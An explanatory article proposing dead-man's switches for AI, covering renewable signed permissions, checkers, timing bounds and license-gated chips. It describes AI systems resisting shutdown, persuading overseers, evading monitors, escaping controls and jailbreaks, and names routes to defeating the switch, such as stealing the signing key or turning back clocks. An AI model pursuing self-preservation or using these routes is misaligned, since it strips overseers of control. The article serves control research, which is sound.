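# Dead-man's switches for AI systems: shutdown by default unless humans renew permission to run

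## What a dead-man's switch is, and why it is proposed for AI

A dead-man's switch is a control that stops a machine unless a person keeps signaling that it may go on. The best-known example is the pedal or handle in a train driver's cab. The train runs only while the driver holds the pedal down, so if the driver faints or dies, the pedal comes up, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. The US rule for passenger trains, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires the train to brake automatically if the operator loses proper contact with the control. Every walk-behind lawn mower sold in the United States since 1982 also has a lever that the user must keep squeezed against the handle, and the blades must stop within three seconds of its release.

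The switch spread when drivers began to work alone. A steam locomotive carried a fireman, who could almost always stop the train if the engineer collapsed, but electric trams and subway trains needed only one person at the controls. In North America, the Birney Safety Car, a mass-produced tram for a one-man crew, brought dead-man controls into wide use. A 1918 subway wreck on Malbone Street in Brooklyn then pushed operators to fit them everywhere, although the motorman had not collapsed.

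Some writers on AI safety now propose the same arrangement for AI systems. A system would shut down unless people kept renewing its permission to run.

Unlike a dead-man's switch, an emergency stop, such as the red button on a factory machine, lets the machine run until someone recognizes a danger, reaches the button and presses it. Most mechanisms that people call AI kill switches work this way. The Kill Switch Act, a US bill of 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. An official would first have to decide that the model needed to be shut down.

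A machine is default-on if it keeps running when nobody acts, and default-off if it stops. In July 2005, a Canadian National freight train ran past a stop signal at Anding, Mississippi, and hit another train head-on, killing all four crew members. Its lead locomotive had no alerter, a device that sounds an alarm at intervals and brakes the train if the engineer does not respond. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (Federal Register, 2012), an alerter would have sounded four or five times in the four minutes after the train passed the signal before the stop signal, and would have stopped the train if nobody responded. Without an alerter, the train was default-on, so it could keep moving with an inattentive crew.

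### Detecting silence, stopping, and ending up somewhere safe

Any dead-man's switch must detect that approval is missing, stop the machine, and leave it in a safe state. The EU's technical regulation for locomotives and passenger trains (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025) specifies the first two in detail. Equipment in the cab must monitor the driver's use of pedals, buttons and other controls whenever the train is moving. If the driver touches none of them for a period the railway sets between 5 and 60 seconds, the equipment must give a warning and then brake.

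A driver who holds one control down continuously also counts as inactive after at most 60 seconds. This rule addresses a known failure, seen at Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, when a driver died of a heart attack and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. If the full service brake does not take effect, the emergency brake must engage. The regulation also requires an estimate of how often the equipment would fail to detect an inactive driver.

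A train's safe state is easy to identify because the train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. If the pilot of a Piper PA-46, a light airplane, becomes unresponsive, its automatic system takes the plane down to a lower altitude, where there is more oxygen. Since 2019, one Garmin cockpit system has been able to fly to the nearest airport and land.

For AI, the safe state is less obvious. An early version of the idea, in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), would put a dead-man component in every computing device. If a regular "All-OK" signal failed to arrive, the device would enter a safe mode that blocks artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI far more capable than people) while ordinary users notice no difference. Other proposals would cut the power, which is safe only if nobody depends on the system. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer,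 2026) raises this worry about a different proposal, in which the AI system itself seeks to be shut down. People might come to rely on such a system completely, perhaps for their survival, before it succeeds in switching itself off. The same harm could follow if a system shut down because its permission to run had lapsed.

The designers of a dead-man's switch choose what it does when humans stop responding, and that action need not be safe. The US Strategic Air Command fitted its nuclear bombers with a switch that, once armed, would detonate the weapons if the aircraft dropped below a set altitude, most likely because an enemy had shot it down. Russia's Dead Hand system allows a nuclear launch under certain conditions even after the country's leaders are dead. Engineers call such designs fail-deadly. They detect the absence of humans as a train's switch does, but respond by attacking instead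 of stopping.

### The shutdown problem

People who worry about advanced AI have a particular reason to care whether a system stops or keeps running by default. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard illustration, a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. The machine cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off first. If it is intelligent enough to work this out, it has a reason to disable its off-switch, even though nobody instructed it to survive and it need not fear anything or value its own existence. The same reasoning applies if the goal is curing cancer or calculating digits of pi. The shutdown problem is that a system with almost any goal may do better at that goal by staying on.

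"Almost" matters. Conitzer builds his paper on the exception, a system whose main goal is to be shut down, and most goals that people would pay for are not like that. He also cites a small piece of experimental support. Researchers trained game-playing agents by curiosity, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agents learned to avoid dying even though death only sent them back to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar. Avoiding death in a video game is a long way from plotting against an operator, but the result does show self-preservation arising from a reward that never mentioned it. (Formal results on when an agent has such incentives are a separate matter.)

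A plan to monitor AI systems and shut down any that become dangerous could therefore fail, because a system may already be able to prevent the shutdown by the time the danger is clear.

When a person decides whether to shut down an AI system, that person is in effect part of the off-switch, and the system can influence them with words. Conitzer imagines a system inside the strongest software enclosure its builders can make, able to exchange only text messages with the outside. The system could use those messages to convince a human to change the enclosure, which limits how strong the enclosure can be. A useful system needs some channel of this sort. Talking to the person in charge may therefore be the easiest way to stay on, and it requires no hacking, self-copying or sabotage.

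Conitzer names two conditions for any scheme that relies on humans to decide about shutdown. They must be able to judge whether the system should stop, and they must act on that judgment. He thinks neither is a given, because people may have trouble assessing the system and may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. A default-off rule helps with part of the second condition, because the system shuts down instead of continuing to run when someone has doubts but does nothing. It doesn't help people judge the system, and it doesn't remove the temptation, since the person who enjoys the benefits is often the one who would be asked to renew permission.

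### The case for reversing the default

The simplest argument for default-off is that it doesn't require anyone to detect a threat first. Under default-on, every safeguard depends on detection, which is unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had run 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its own automated monitor in ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped the monitor every time, and it reliably caught only eight. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face this year, but it made that claim in hindsight, about an attack it already knew of.

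OpenAI has since reversed the default in a small way. When its monitor raises an alarm, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they now have to pause if they are unsure. But the rule applies only after an alarm, and as Axios describes it, somebody still has to pause the activity. A full reversal would apply even when no alarm has sounded. One version is the chips that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, which would not run without valid authorization.

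Jesper L. made the general case in *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a short October 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety has long been discussed. The post, which drew six comments, is a call for discussion rather than a worked-out design. It mainly contrasts a tripwire, which fires only if a monitor detects a specific warning sign, with a dead-man's switch, which fires unless somebody checks in to confirm that all is well.

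The simplest design in the post is a mechanical timer that cuts power to a cluster of AI chips unless an operator resets it. In a second example, a one-week timer is locked into the hardware with encryption. When it expires, it shuts down a model in training, except for the minimum needed to avoid permanent harm to its weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned). An AI system that seized control and locked out its operators would have at most a week before shutdown, provided it could not reset the timer itself.

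Jesper L. adds the political argument that investors and companies who trust their AI give up little by accepting the switch, because they do not expect it to fire and can reset it if it fires by mistake. This may well be right about what companies would accept, but it should worry anyone who wants the switch to constrain them. A company that can easily reset the timer after a shutdown can just as easily reset it beforehand to prevent one.

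Two of the post's examples don't fit its definition of a dead-man's switch. They are tripwires, because they depend on somebody noticing trouble. One would cut off public access to a model after enough indicators showed it was going wrong. The other, a legal version, would require an audit and a halt after a major incident.

The commenters were doubtful. One thought the switch was better than nothing but no solution, since a superintelligence could easily subvert it. Jesper L. agreed about superintelligence but wants the switch for earlier systems, arguing that current AI cannot hide all its deception, so the switch would probably trigger before a system that could was in use. This argument relies on detection, because operators who notice no deception will keep resetting the timer. Without detection, the timer stops a system only if its operators are dead, absent, locked out or unable to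 decide.

Another commenter pointed out that a physical switch stops only the machines connected to it. For the switch to work, developers could not publish the model for others to run, and would have to keep it from copying itself elsewhere or persuading someone to copy it. The commenter thought that anyone who can guarantee all that has probably solved alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals we want) and no longer needs the switch. I would not go that far, because keeping the model's files inside a data center is a security problem that people can work on without knowing how to give a system good goals. But the commenter is right about the switch's limits, and the Hugging Face attack has made them more pressing, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended controls. One reply in the thread said that cutting off 60 percent of ChatGPT's processors would make the whole model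 dumber at once. That is probably wrong, because a provider runs many copies of a model side by side, and losing processors mostly means fewer copies.

One commenter, citing *Dr. Strangelove*, the film in which a rogue American general orders a nuclear strike on his own, objected that someone with access to the switch could threaten the AI system with shutdown unless it did what they wanted. The commenter considered this unlikely, because several people would have to collude without fear that one of them would report the others. That is true if any one of several people can reset the timer, since a blackmailer would have to win over all the rest. But if all of them have to sign, one person can carry out the threat by refusing.

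### What an approval certifies

Pressing a pedal, resetting a timer and signing a renewal are all forms of approval, but they can show different things: that a human is present, is willing to let the machine keep running, or has examined the evidence about whether it should.

The least a dead-man's switch can show is that someone is present, and the pedal at Waterfall did not even show that the driver was alive. Showing that someone is willing to let the machine keep running takes a deliberate act by a person who is awake and free to refuse. Alerters, which require a driver to keep responding to a signal, are meant to secure something close to this, but they can fail because a repeated response becomes automatic. After two freight trains collided at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, US investigators concluded that one engineer could have cancelled his alerter by reflex while asleep, according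 to the Federal Register.

A heartbeat is a frequent signal that shows only that someone is present and willing to renew permission. The weekly reset in Jesper L.'s example is a heartbeat unless the operator has to do something more before pressing the button. Requiring this reset would stop an AI system that had locked its operators out, but it would let a system that had deceived them run for another week.

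Certifying that somebody has looked at the evidence requires a substantive review, meaning one that can end in refusal. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a demanding form of this review. An AI system would need a human's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "Okay." The system might have to teach the person the background first, and perhaps quiz them to check that they had understood. The authorizer, the person whose approval counts, would therefore learn about the decision from the system requesting approval.

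## The renewal cycle: issuing permission, counting down and stopping

An approval, whether a button press or the outcome of a long review, controls a machine only if something stops the machine when the approval is missing. For an AI system, that requires a permission with an end date, a checker that reads it, a clock, a way to deliver renewals, and equipment that halts the system (the stop path). The AI system or its operator might tamper with any of these, so most of the design work goes into preventing that.

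### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a company runs a model on weekly permissions. At noon on Monday the authorizer signs a short digital document that lists the model version, the machines it may run on, any limits on what it may do, a serial number, and an expiry time of noon the following Monday. Without a signature, an AI system that can write files could write its own permission. The signature is a number that the authorizer's computer calculates from the document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since.

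Anyone who can use the secret key can renew permission, so the key needs more protection than any other part of the switch. If it sits on a server where a program can use it, an AI system that breaks into the server can renew its own permission. A company can instead keep the key on a small device that signs only when a person touches it. It can also require signatures from any three of five people, so that one absent or stubborn person cannot stop the system and one bribed or deceived person cannot keep it running.

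The checker holds the public key. It confirms the signature, compares the listed version with the model that is running, and compares the end date with the clock. It has to sit outside the AI system because a language model is an unreliable judge of its own authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of how AI systems get authority to act on other software, and say designers should treat the model's output as only one input to the decision about permission. They assume that models make mistakes, not that models are malicious. A switch meant to hold against a system that resists shutdown needs more separation, such as a checker on its own computer or chip, because a system that controls a computer also controls any checking program on it.

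The checker should also "fail closed", meaning a crash, an unreadable permission or a missing file has the same effect as a lapse. Otherwise the easiest way to defeat the switch would be to break the checker.

An AI system that can set back the checker's clock can keep running without a renewal. Ordinary computers get the time from a network, so whoever controls the network can give them a false time. A safer checker has its own clock or a counter that only goes up, or it limits each permission to an amount of computation instead of a length of time. The checker can also reject any permission with a lower serial number than the last one it accepted, even if somebody has turned the clock back. If the switch is supposed to bind the company as well as the model, the company's own engineers must not be able to reset the clock either.

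If no new permission arrives before noon the next Monday, the checker shuts the system down, whether the cause is a refusal, a death, a lost key or a cut cable. Anyone who can block the renewals, such as a competitor, a saboteur or a careless technician, can therefore shut the system down. Sending renewals over several separate channels reduces this risk, provided that the AI system controls none of them and every renewal needs a valid signature.

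The stop path must not depend on the AI system, and preferably not on any person. A shutdown command sent over a network is a weak stop path because it can get lost and depends on software at the other end to carry it out. A relay that connects the power only while the checker supplies it with current is stronger, because the power goes off if the checker cuts the current or fails. An operator can test this by deliberately letting a permission lapse from time to time. Few companies would want to do so, but a stop path that has never been used may well be broken.

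### How long the system can run after people go silent

Call the renewal period T and the grace period G. The worst case is that every human stops approving immediately after a renewal. The permission then has its full length left to run, the grace period follows, and the system must be off after

T + G.

If people go silent at time x after the renewal, the system has T − x + G left. The average is T/2 + G when the silence begins at a random moment in the period.

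| Renewal period T | Grace period G | Longest run after silence | Average run after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 8 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 65 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 25 hours | 24.5 hours |

In the last row, the operator moves from weekly permissions to an hourly heartbeat but keeps the one-day grace period. This cuts the worst case from eight days to 25 hours, but 24 of those hours are grace, so shortening T further would save less than one more hour.

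Real equipment can add delays to the worst case given by the formula. If the checker reads the clock every ten minutes and a clean shutdown takes twenty, the worst case grows by half an hour unless the designers have counted both delays in G. That hardly matters in the eight-day case, but it makes the 65-minute case almost 50 percent longer. A clock that runs one percent slow adds about 1.7 hours to a week.

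Early renewal is a bigger problem. Suppose an authorizer sensibly signs three days early, and the new week begins when the old one ends. The system then has ten days of permission left, and with the one-day grace period it could run for eleven days without another renewal. Starting the new week at the signature keeps the limit at eight days, including the grace period.

Signing ahead for a vacation is worse still. If the authorizer signs four weekly permissions in one sitting and a colleague or a script releases them one at a time, the worst case grows from 8 days to 29. Each permission would pass the check because it is valid in its own week. The checker can prevent this by issuing a new random number every week that the authorizer must include in the signed document, since nobody can sign a permission containing that number before it is issued.

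Law can also lengthen the grace period G. Some licensing rules keep an old license in force while an agency considers a late renewal, so G lasts until the agency decides.

T + G limits how long a system can run after approval stops, but it sets no limit while somebody keeps signing renewals. A dead-man's switch is also slow when an authorizer learns of a danger partway through a period. With a weekly permission, she might have to wait days for it to expire, so an operator still needs an emergency stop.

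### Leases, watchdog timers and expiring credentials

Computer engineers have relied on permission that runs out for decades, though mostly to deal with broken machines.

Cary Gray and David Cheriton, computer scientists at Stanford, introduced the lease in 1989 for file systems in which many computers keep local copies of files held on a central server. Before the server lets anyone change a file, it must make sure that no other computer is still relying on the old version. If one of those computers has crashed or lost its connection, the server could wait forever for its answer. A lease lets each computer rely on its copy only for a fixed term, which the computer can renew. When a computer doesn't answer, the server waits for that computer's lease to run out and then allows the change, without having to determine what went wrong.

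Their analysis favored leases lasting seconds, since a short lease limits the wait when a computer fails. They also worked out which clock errors matter. A leaseholder whose clock runs slow keeps using its copy after the server considers the lease over, so the two can disagree about what the file contains. One whose clock runs fast only gives up the lease too early and has to ask again. In an AI system, a slow clock in the checker likewise extends the permission without anyone deciding to, while a fast one causes a premature shutdown. If the checker's clock has to err, designers should therefore prefer that it run fast.

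This scheme, however, depends on an honest leaseholder that checks its own clock and stops relying on the file when its time is up. The scheme can handle crashes and lost messages, but a leaseholder that cheated would defeat it. This is the main reason a lease cannot simply carry over to an AI system that might want to keep running.

A watchdog timer is more like a train's dead-man's pedal. It is a hardware counter that counts down and restarts the device if it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the counter to its starting value. If the software freezes, the resets stop and the device restarts. Engineers use watchdogs especially in equipment that is hard to reach and restart by hand, such as spacecraft.

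Watchdogs can fail in a well-known way when a programmer, tired of false alarms or in a hurry, has a small separate routine reset the counter at regular intervals. The main program can then freeze while the routine keeps running, so the watchdog still receives its signal on time from a device that has stopped working. The usual advice is to reset the counter only after confirming that each important task has made progress. A heartbeat for an AI system can fail in the same way if the signal comes from something other than the person whose presence it is supposed to show.

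The nearest precedent in current AI practice is the short-lived credential. An AI agent is a system that acts through other software, for instance by sending email or changing a database. To do this it needs a credential, a digital key that the other software accepts. The simplest kind works for whoever holds it until somebody cancels it, and in their survey, Surapani and colleagues rate cancellation of such keys as manual and irregular. They favor a permanent record of who the agent is and who answers for it, combined with narrow credentials that expire quickly. In the strictest version, the agent gets a credential only when a particular action needs one.

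The survey also lists events that should lead an operator to cancel an agent's credentials: a finished or cancelled task, a changed model, a leaked key, a corrupted memory, strange patterns of use, or hidden instructions in something the agent has read. If nobody notices one of these events, credentials with an expiry date will still stop working within a known time.

Three of the survey's other points bear directly on a switch for a whole AI system.

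- An agent's powers can grow without any change to the model. If an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments, the survey's answer is a new approval. A weekly permission should therefore list the tools along with the model version, or the authorizer will have approved a system that no longer exists.
- Agents hand work to other agents and pass authority along with it. The permission at the end of such a chain can outlast the one at the start, and the survey counts cancelling credentials along a whole chain as an unsolved problem. T + G holds only if no credential that an agent passes on runs past the end of the permission it came from. One existing type of credential, called a macaroon, lets its holder add restrictions, including an earlier end date, before passing it on. This works only if the software that finally receives it understands the restrictions.
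- An agent needs some credential in order to ask for its first credential. The survey's way out is to separate proof of identity from authority to act. A system restarting after a lapse could use the same split. It would be able to identify itself and ask for permission, and do nothing else until it got an answer.

The survey is a narrative review of 89 sources selected from about 180, and it does not claim to cover the field systematically. It identifies enforcement while agents are running as one of the main gaps. It also warns that burdensome procedures push people to set up unregistered agents. If renewals are a nuisance, some staff will run agents that the switch cannot stop.

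### What happens at a lapse

An immediate stop is the easiest kind to enforce because the equipment cuts the power or ends the programs without needing the AI system to do anything. But it interrupts whatever the system was doing, which may leave a payment sent but not recorded, or a database half moved.

Staged throttling spreads the stop over the grace period. If that period is a day, the operator might refuse new users at once, halve the system's computing power after eight hours, and cut it off from the internet after sixteen. This warns people while there is still time to act. If the authorizer forgot to renew, complaints will remind her. Throttling also limits what the system can do while it runs without permission.

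The system can instead continue to a safe stopping point, finishing its current task and saving its work. If the AI system judges when it has reached that point, it can always find something else to finish, so the checker must cut the system off when G ends, whether or not the work is done.

The fourth possibility is to move users to a weaker model that people trust more. An authorizer who knows that a lapse will hurt thousands of people is under pressure to sign, and a fallback reduces that pressure by making a lapse less harmful. But somebody has to test the weaker model in each job beforehand and keep enough spare computers ready for the extra load. The weaker model also needs its own permission with a different end date, or both will stop together. And it may share the flaw that worried the authorizer, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards sometimes works on its predecessor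 too.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent evidence of the harm an abrupt stop can do comes from a government order rather than a lapse in permission. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos had fewer, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defending computer systems. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US government ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic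 believed the reason was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, which covered only some users. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Likewise, a partial permission can lapse for one group of users or one kind of task only if the operator has already built a way to tell them apart.

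Anthropic's other models kept running, and people who started a new chat with Claude got a weaker one automatically. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, the company told developers that new sessions in its own products would open on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Sessions already open on Fable 5 would end with an error. Requests to Fable 5 from other companies' software would fail, so those companies had to switch to another model themselves.

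The evidence of harm is mostly testimony. In *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, an article from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Ashish Tandon of the security company Indusface called the episode "an operational shock" for Indian businesses, which had neither warning nor recourse. Chandrakant Agrawal of AppSquadz said a company that loses a model can lose whole processes it has redesigned around AI. Nobody in the article puts a figure on the damage, and some of the executives quoted work for companies that sell digital security. The model had been public for three days, hardly long enough for anyone to rebuild a business around it, so their remarks are better read as a forecast of what losing an established model would do.

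Others objected more to losing access than to losing it suddenly. Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban, Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model. So a stop can reduce security as well as convenience if it cuts off people who protect other systems.

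The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Mythos 5 had already returned for a set of US organizations after an approval on June 26, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company says several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, and it disputed throughout that the finding justified a recall. Since the relaunch, Opus 4.8 has answered any Fable 5 request that triggers the filter, so one request can be rerouted without shutting down the whole model.

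Fable 5 ran by default until the letter arrived. If it had been running on a weekly permission issued at its release, an authorizer who shared the government's worry on June 12 could have declined to renew, but the model could have kept running until June 16, plus any grace period, rather than stopping within 90 minutes. The stop would also have been less disruptive, because every customer would have known from the start that the model might stop on June 16 and could have arranged a substitute. This tradeoff between speed and warning is a reason to have both kinds of stop.

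### An expired certificate, and the cure

Unintended lapses are common enough in computing that their effects are well documented. A security certificate is a signed digital permission with an end date, in which an issuer vouches that a key belongs to a particular website, company or program. Forgetting to replace one before it expires can be expensive.

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile operator O2. The software, which tracked users' connections as they moved around the network, stopped working. All 25 million of O2's direct customers lost service, as did customers of smaller operators that used its network, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom. The outage lasted almost 23 hours. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) cited an initial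 analysis that blamed an expired certificate in two versions of the software. Tech Monitor (2018) reported that operators in an estimated 11 countries were affected.

O2 had a team on the problem within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took around 12 hours. Engineers then brought the network back in stages so that returning traffic would not overload it. An AI service that many people depend on could face a similar delay, since a late signature renews permission to run but does not instantly restore the service.

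Nobody had told O2 about the certificate, which Ericsson's programmers had written into the software itself. The regulator, Ofcom, found that O2's tests were robust but not designed to catch such an error, and concluded that O2 had broken no rule. A deliberate switch should avoid this problem because the authorizer knows the date. But an AI system depends on components from many suppliers, any of which may contain its own end date, and the resulting shutdown would look much like a lapse of the main permission. Because many copies of the Ericsson software shared one date, operators in several countries had outages on the same day. A provider that gave all its AI systems the same Monday noon deadline would be taking the same risk.

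Ofcom told operators to get assurances from suppliers about how they handle certificates, and began asking operators how they manage expiry dates. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, has gone further, for reasons that had little to do with O2. In April 2025 it voted to shorten the life of website certificates in steps. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 by March 2029.

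Shorter certificate lives create more deadlines to miss, but they are used mainly because cancelling a bad certificate before its end date works poorly. Many browsers accept a certificate if they cannot find out whether its issuer has cancelled it, so cancellation is default-on. Expiry is default-off, so a shorter life reduces how long a thief can use a stolen key.

The deadlines are manageable because software handles the renewals. A website's manager could renew by hand once a year, but few would want to do it eight times. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that has issued free certificates since 2015, made them valid for only 90 days, partly to encourage automation. A program on the website's server requests a new certificate, proves that it controls the site by placing a particular file there, and installs the new certificate. In 2025 Let's Encrypt stopped emailing users about expiring certificates,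 partly because so many had automated renewal.

Automatic renewal works well for websites. No person needs to decide every 47 days whether an online shop may keep running, because the certificate only has to show that the right party controls the site, and a program can do that.

A dead-man's switch for AI is supposed to show that a human still approves, which a program cannot do. An operator who has lost a day's business because an authorizer was on a plane will be tempted to automate renewal with a script that signs every Monday at noon. This would end the outages, and the switch would still stop some things, such as a stolen copy of the model running on computers the script cannot reach. But if all the authorizers died, resigned, were locked out or lost confidence in the system, the script would keep signing. The bound of T + G would still hold but would no longer protect anyone, because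 the clock would never run down. An AI system that took over the operator's computers would also take over the script.

The number of signatures makes this hard to avoid. A weekly permission needs 52 signatures a year, which people can manage. An hourly heartbeat needs 8,760 for a single system, and someone would have to be awake for all of them. Safety in the sense of a small T + G therefore pulls toward automation, which removes the human whose silence the switch was built to detect. (How short a period people can handle well also depends on how much attention they have for each review.)

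One way around this is to run two clocks. A machine sends an hourly heartbeat, a person signs a weekly permission, and the checker accepts a heartbeat only within the dates of a signed permission. A stolen copy stops within about an hour, and if nobody signs, everything still stops within eight days. This works only as long as a person makes the weekly signature. The checker can confirm that the right key signed the right document in the right week, but a script with that person's key would produce an identical signature.

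## Chips that stop working without a fresh license

An operator who owns the computers running an AI system, or anyone who steals them, can remove the checker. Several researchers therefore propose building the checker into the AI chips, so that removing it would probably ruin the chip.

Chips are easier to control than models. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad. The chips that run the largest models are expensive, and only a few companies can design or make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. A rule for those chips could be written without affecting phones, cars and home computers.

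*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains why chips should need repeated permission instead of waiting for a shutdown command. Suppose smugglers take a thousand chips to a shielded building with no internet connection. Nobody can send them an "off" signal, because nobody knows where they are and the signal could not get in. But if the authorizer stops issuing licenses, the chips will stop working when their current ones run out.

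### A countdown inside the chip

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data from one part of the chip to another, and does it only while it has permission. A renewal has four steps:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authorizer, who signs it with a secret key. The signed message is the license.
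3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and checks that the license matches its nonce.
4. If both are right, the block adds a fixed amount to a counter, the usage allowance.

The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The nonce works like the weekly random number that stops an authorizer from signing in advance, and it prevents anyone from reusing an old license. A thief who unplugs a chip to move it erases its remaining allowance. The block holds only the public key, so someone who read the key off the chip still could not sign a license.

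Petrie relies on a published signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, or a little under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand of these circuits would need about 400 million transistors, 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The circuits could still complicate the chip's physical layout, as Petrie acknowledges, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate users from running the chip.

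Petrie wants thousands of blocks on each chip because an attacker normally needs to succeed only once to get past a computer's defenses. Here the attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without harming the circuits next to them, and then do the same on the next chip. The goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret private project with around a billion dollars to spend. A government that has the chips in its own laboratories would be harder to stop. Frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so a few dozen altered chips would be of little use.

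In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) argues that chips need not be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Nuclear inspections work in roughly this way. The blocks should do better against an AI system acting alone, because software cannot rewire a circuit and the blocks are designed to treat everything outside them as untrusted. The system would need a valid license, and influencing the people who sign licenses may be easier than tampering with the chip.

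Nobody has built a chip that stops working without a fresh license. Ansari's April 2026 review puts hardware off-switches in its "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

Petrie also advises making each license last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop the chips. Operators would then have time to repair the connection, send the licenses by satellite or carry them to the data center on a storage device. Longer licenses lengthen the renewal period, which raises the T + G limit on how long a system can run after approvals stop.

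### Three other versions

A license scheme could start sooner on chips that companies have already bought. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed adding the license check by updating the chips' firmware, the low-level software that controls them. The design builds on offline licensing, which the research organization RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both proposed in January 2024.

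In the firmware version, a license is a small file that identifies one chip, has a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. When the chip starts up, it looks for an unused license, checks the regulator's signature, records the serial number and begins counting cycles. When the cycles run out, the chip halts and looks for another license. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, enough to run a chip at 1.8 billion cycles a second for about six and a half days.

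Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust firmware version might take six months to develop and could reach existing chips within a year. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. But someone with physical access and good equipment can defeat firmware more easily than circuits. The firmware design also has two weaknesses as a dead-man's switch.

One problem is that an owner can save up licenses and keep running after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes making chips prove that they have used their old licenses before the regulator sends more. The 2025 design makes saving harder, since a license works only for a nonce that the block has already generated. But each license still adds to the allowance, so the owner would build up a reserve if the authorizer signed too many in a row.

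The other weakness is that the chip has to record used licenses in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If a chip has 100 bits left and each license uses one, it can accept one license about every 18 days over five years of service. A switch for existing chips may therefore need a long renewal period.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting the license check in a dedicated security module on the chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, an "operating license" that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. CNAS compares the license to a product key that unlocks paid software. The manufacturer or regulator might refuse to renew it if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export rules or would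 not take part in a legally required check of what the chip was doing.

Ansari compares scattered blocks with a similar central processor in a sealed enclosure. The enclosure is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole switch. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. It suggested starting with firmware, then making tampering visible to inspectors, and only later trying to make it impossible.

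*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the shortest renewal periods. A "governor" would license a set amount of training or use, measured in time, arithmetic operations or possibly tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If each license covered only a small amount, the model would need new permission almost continuously, and the governor could switch it off by withholding the next license.

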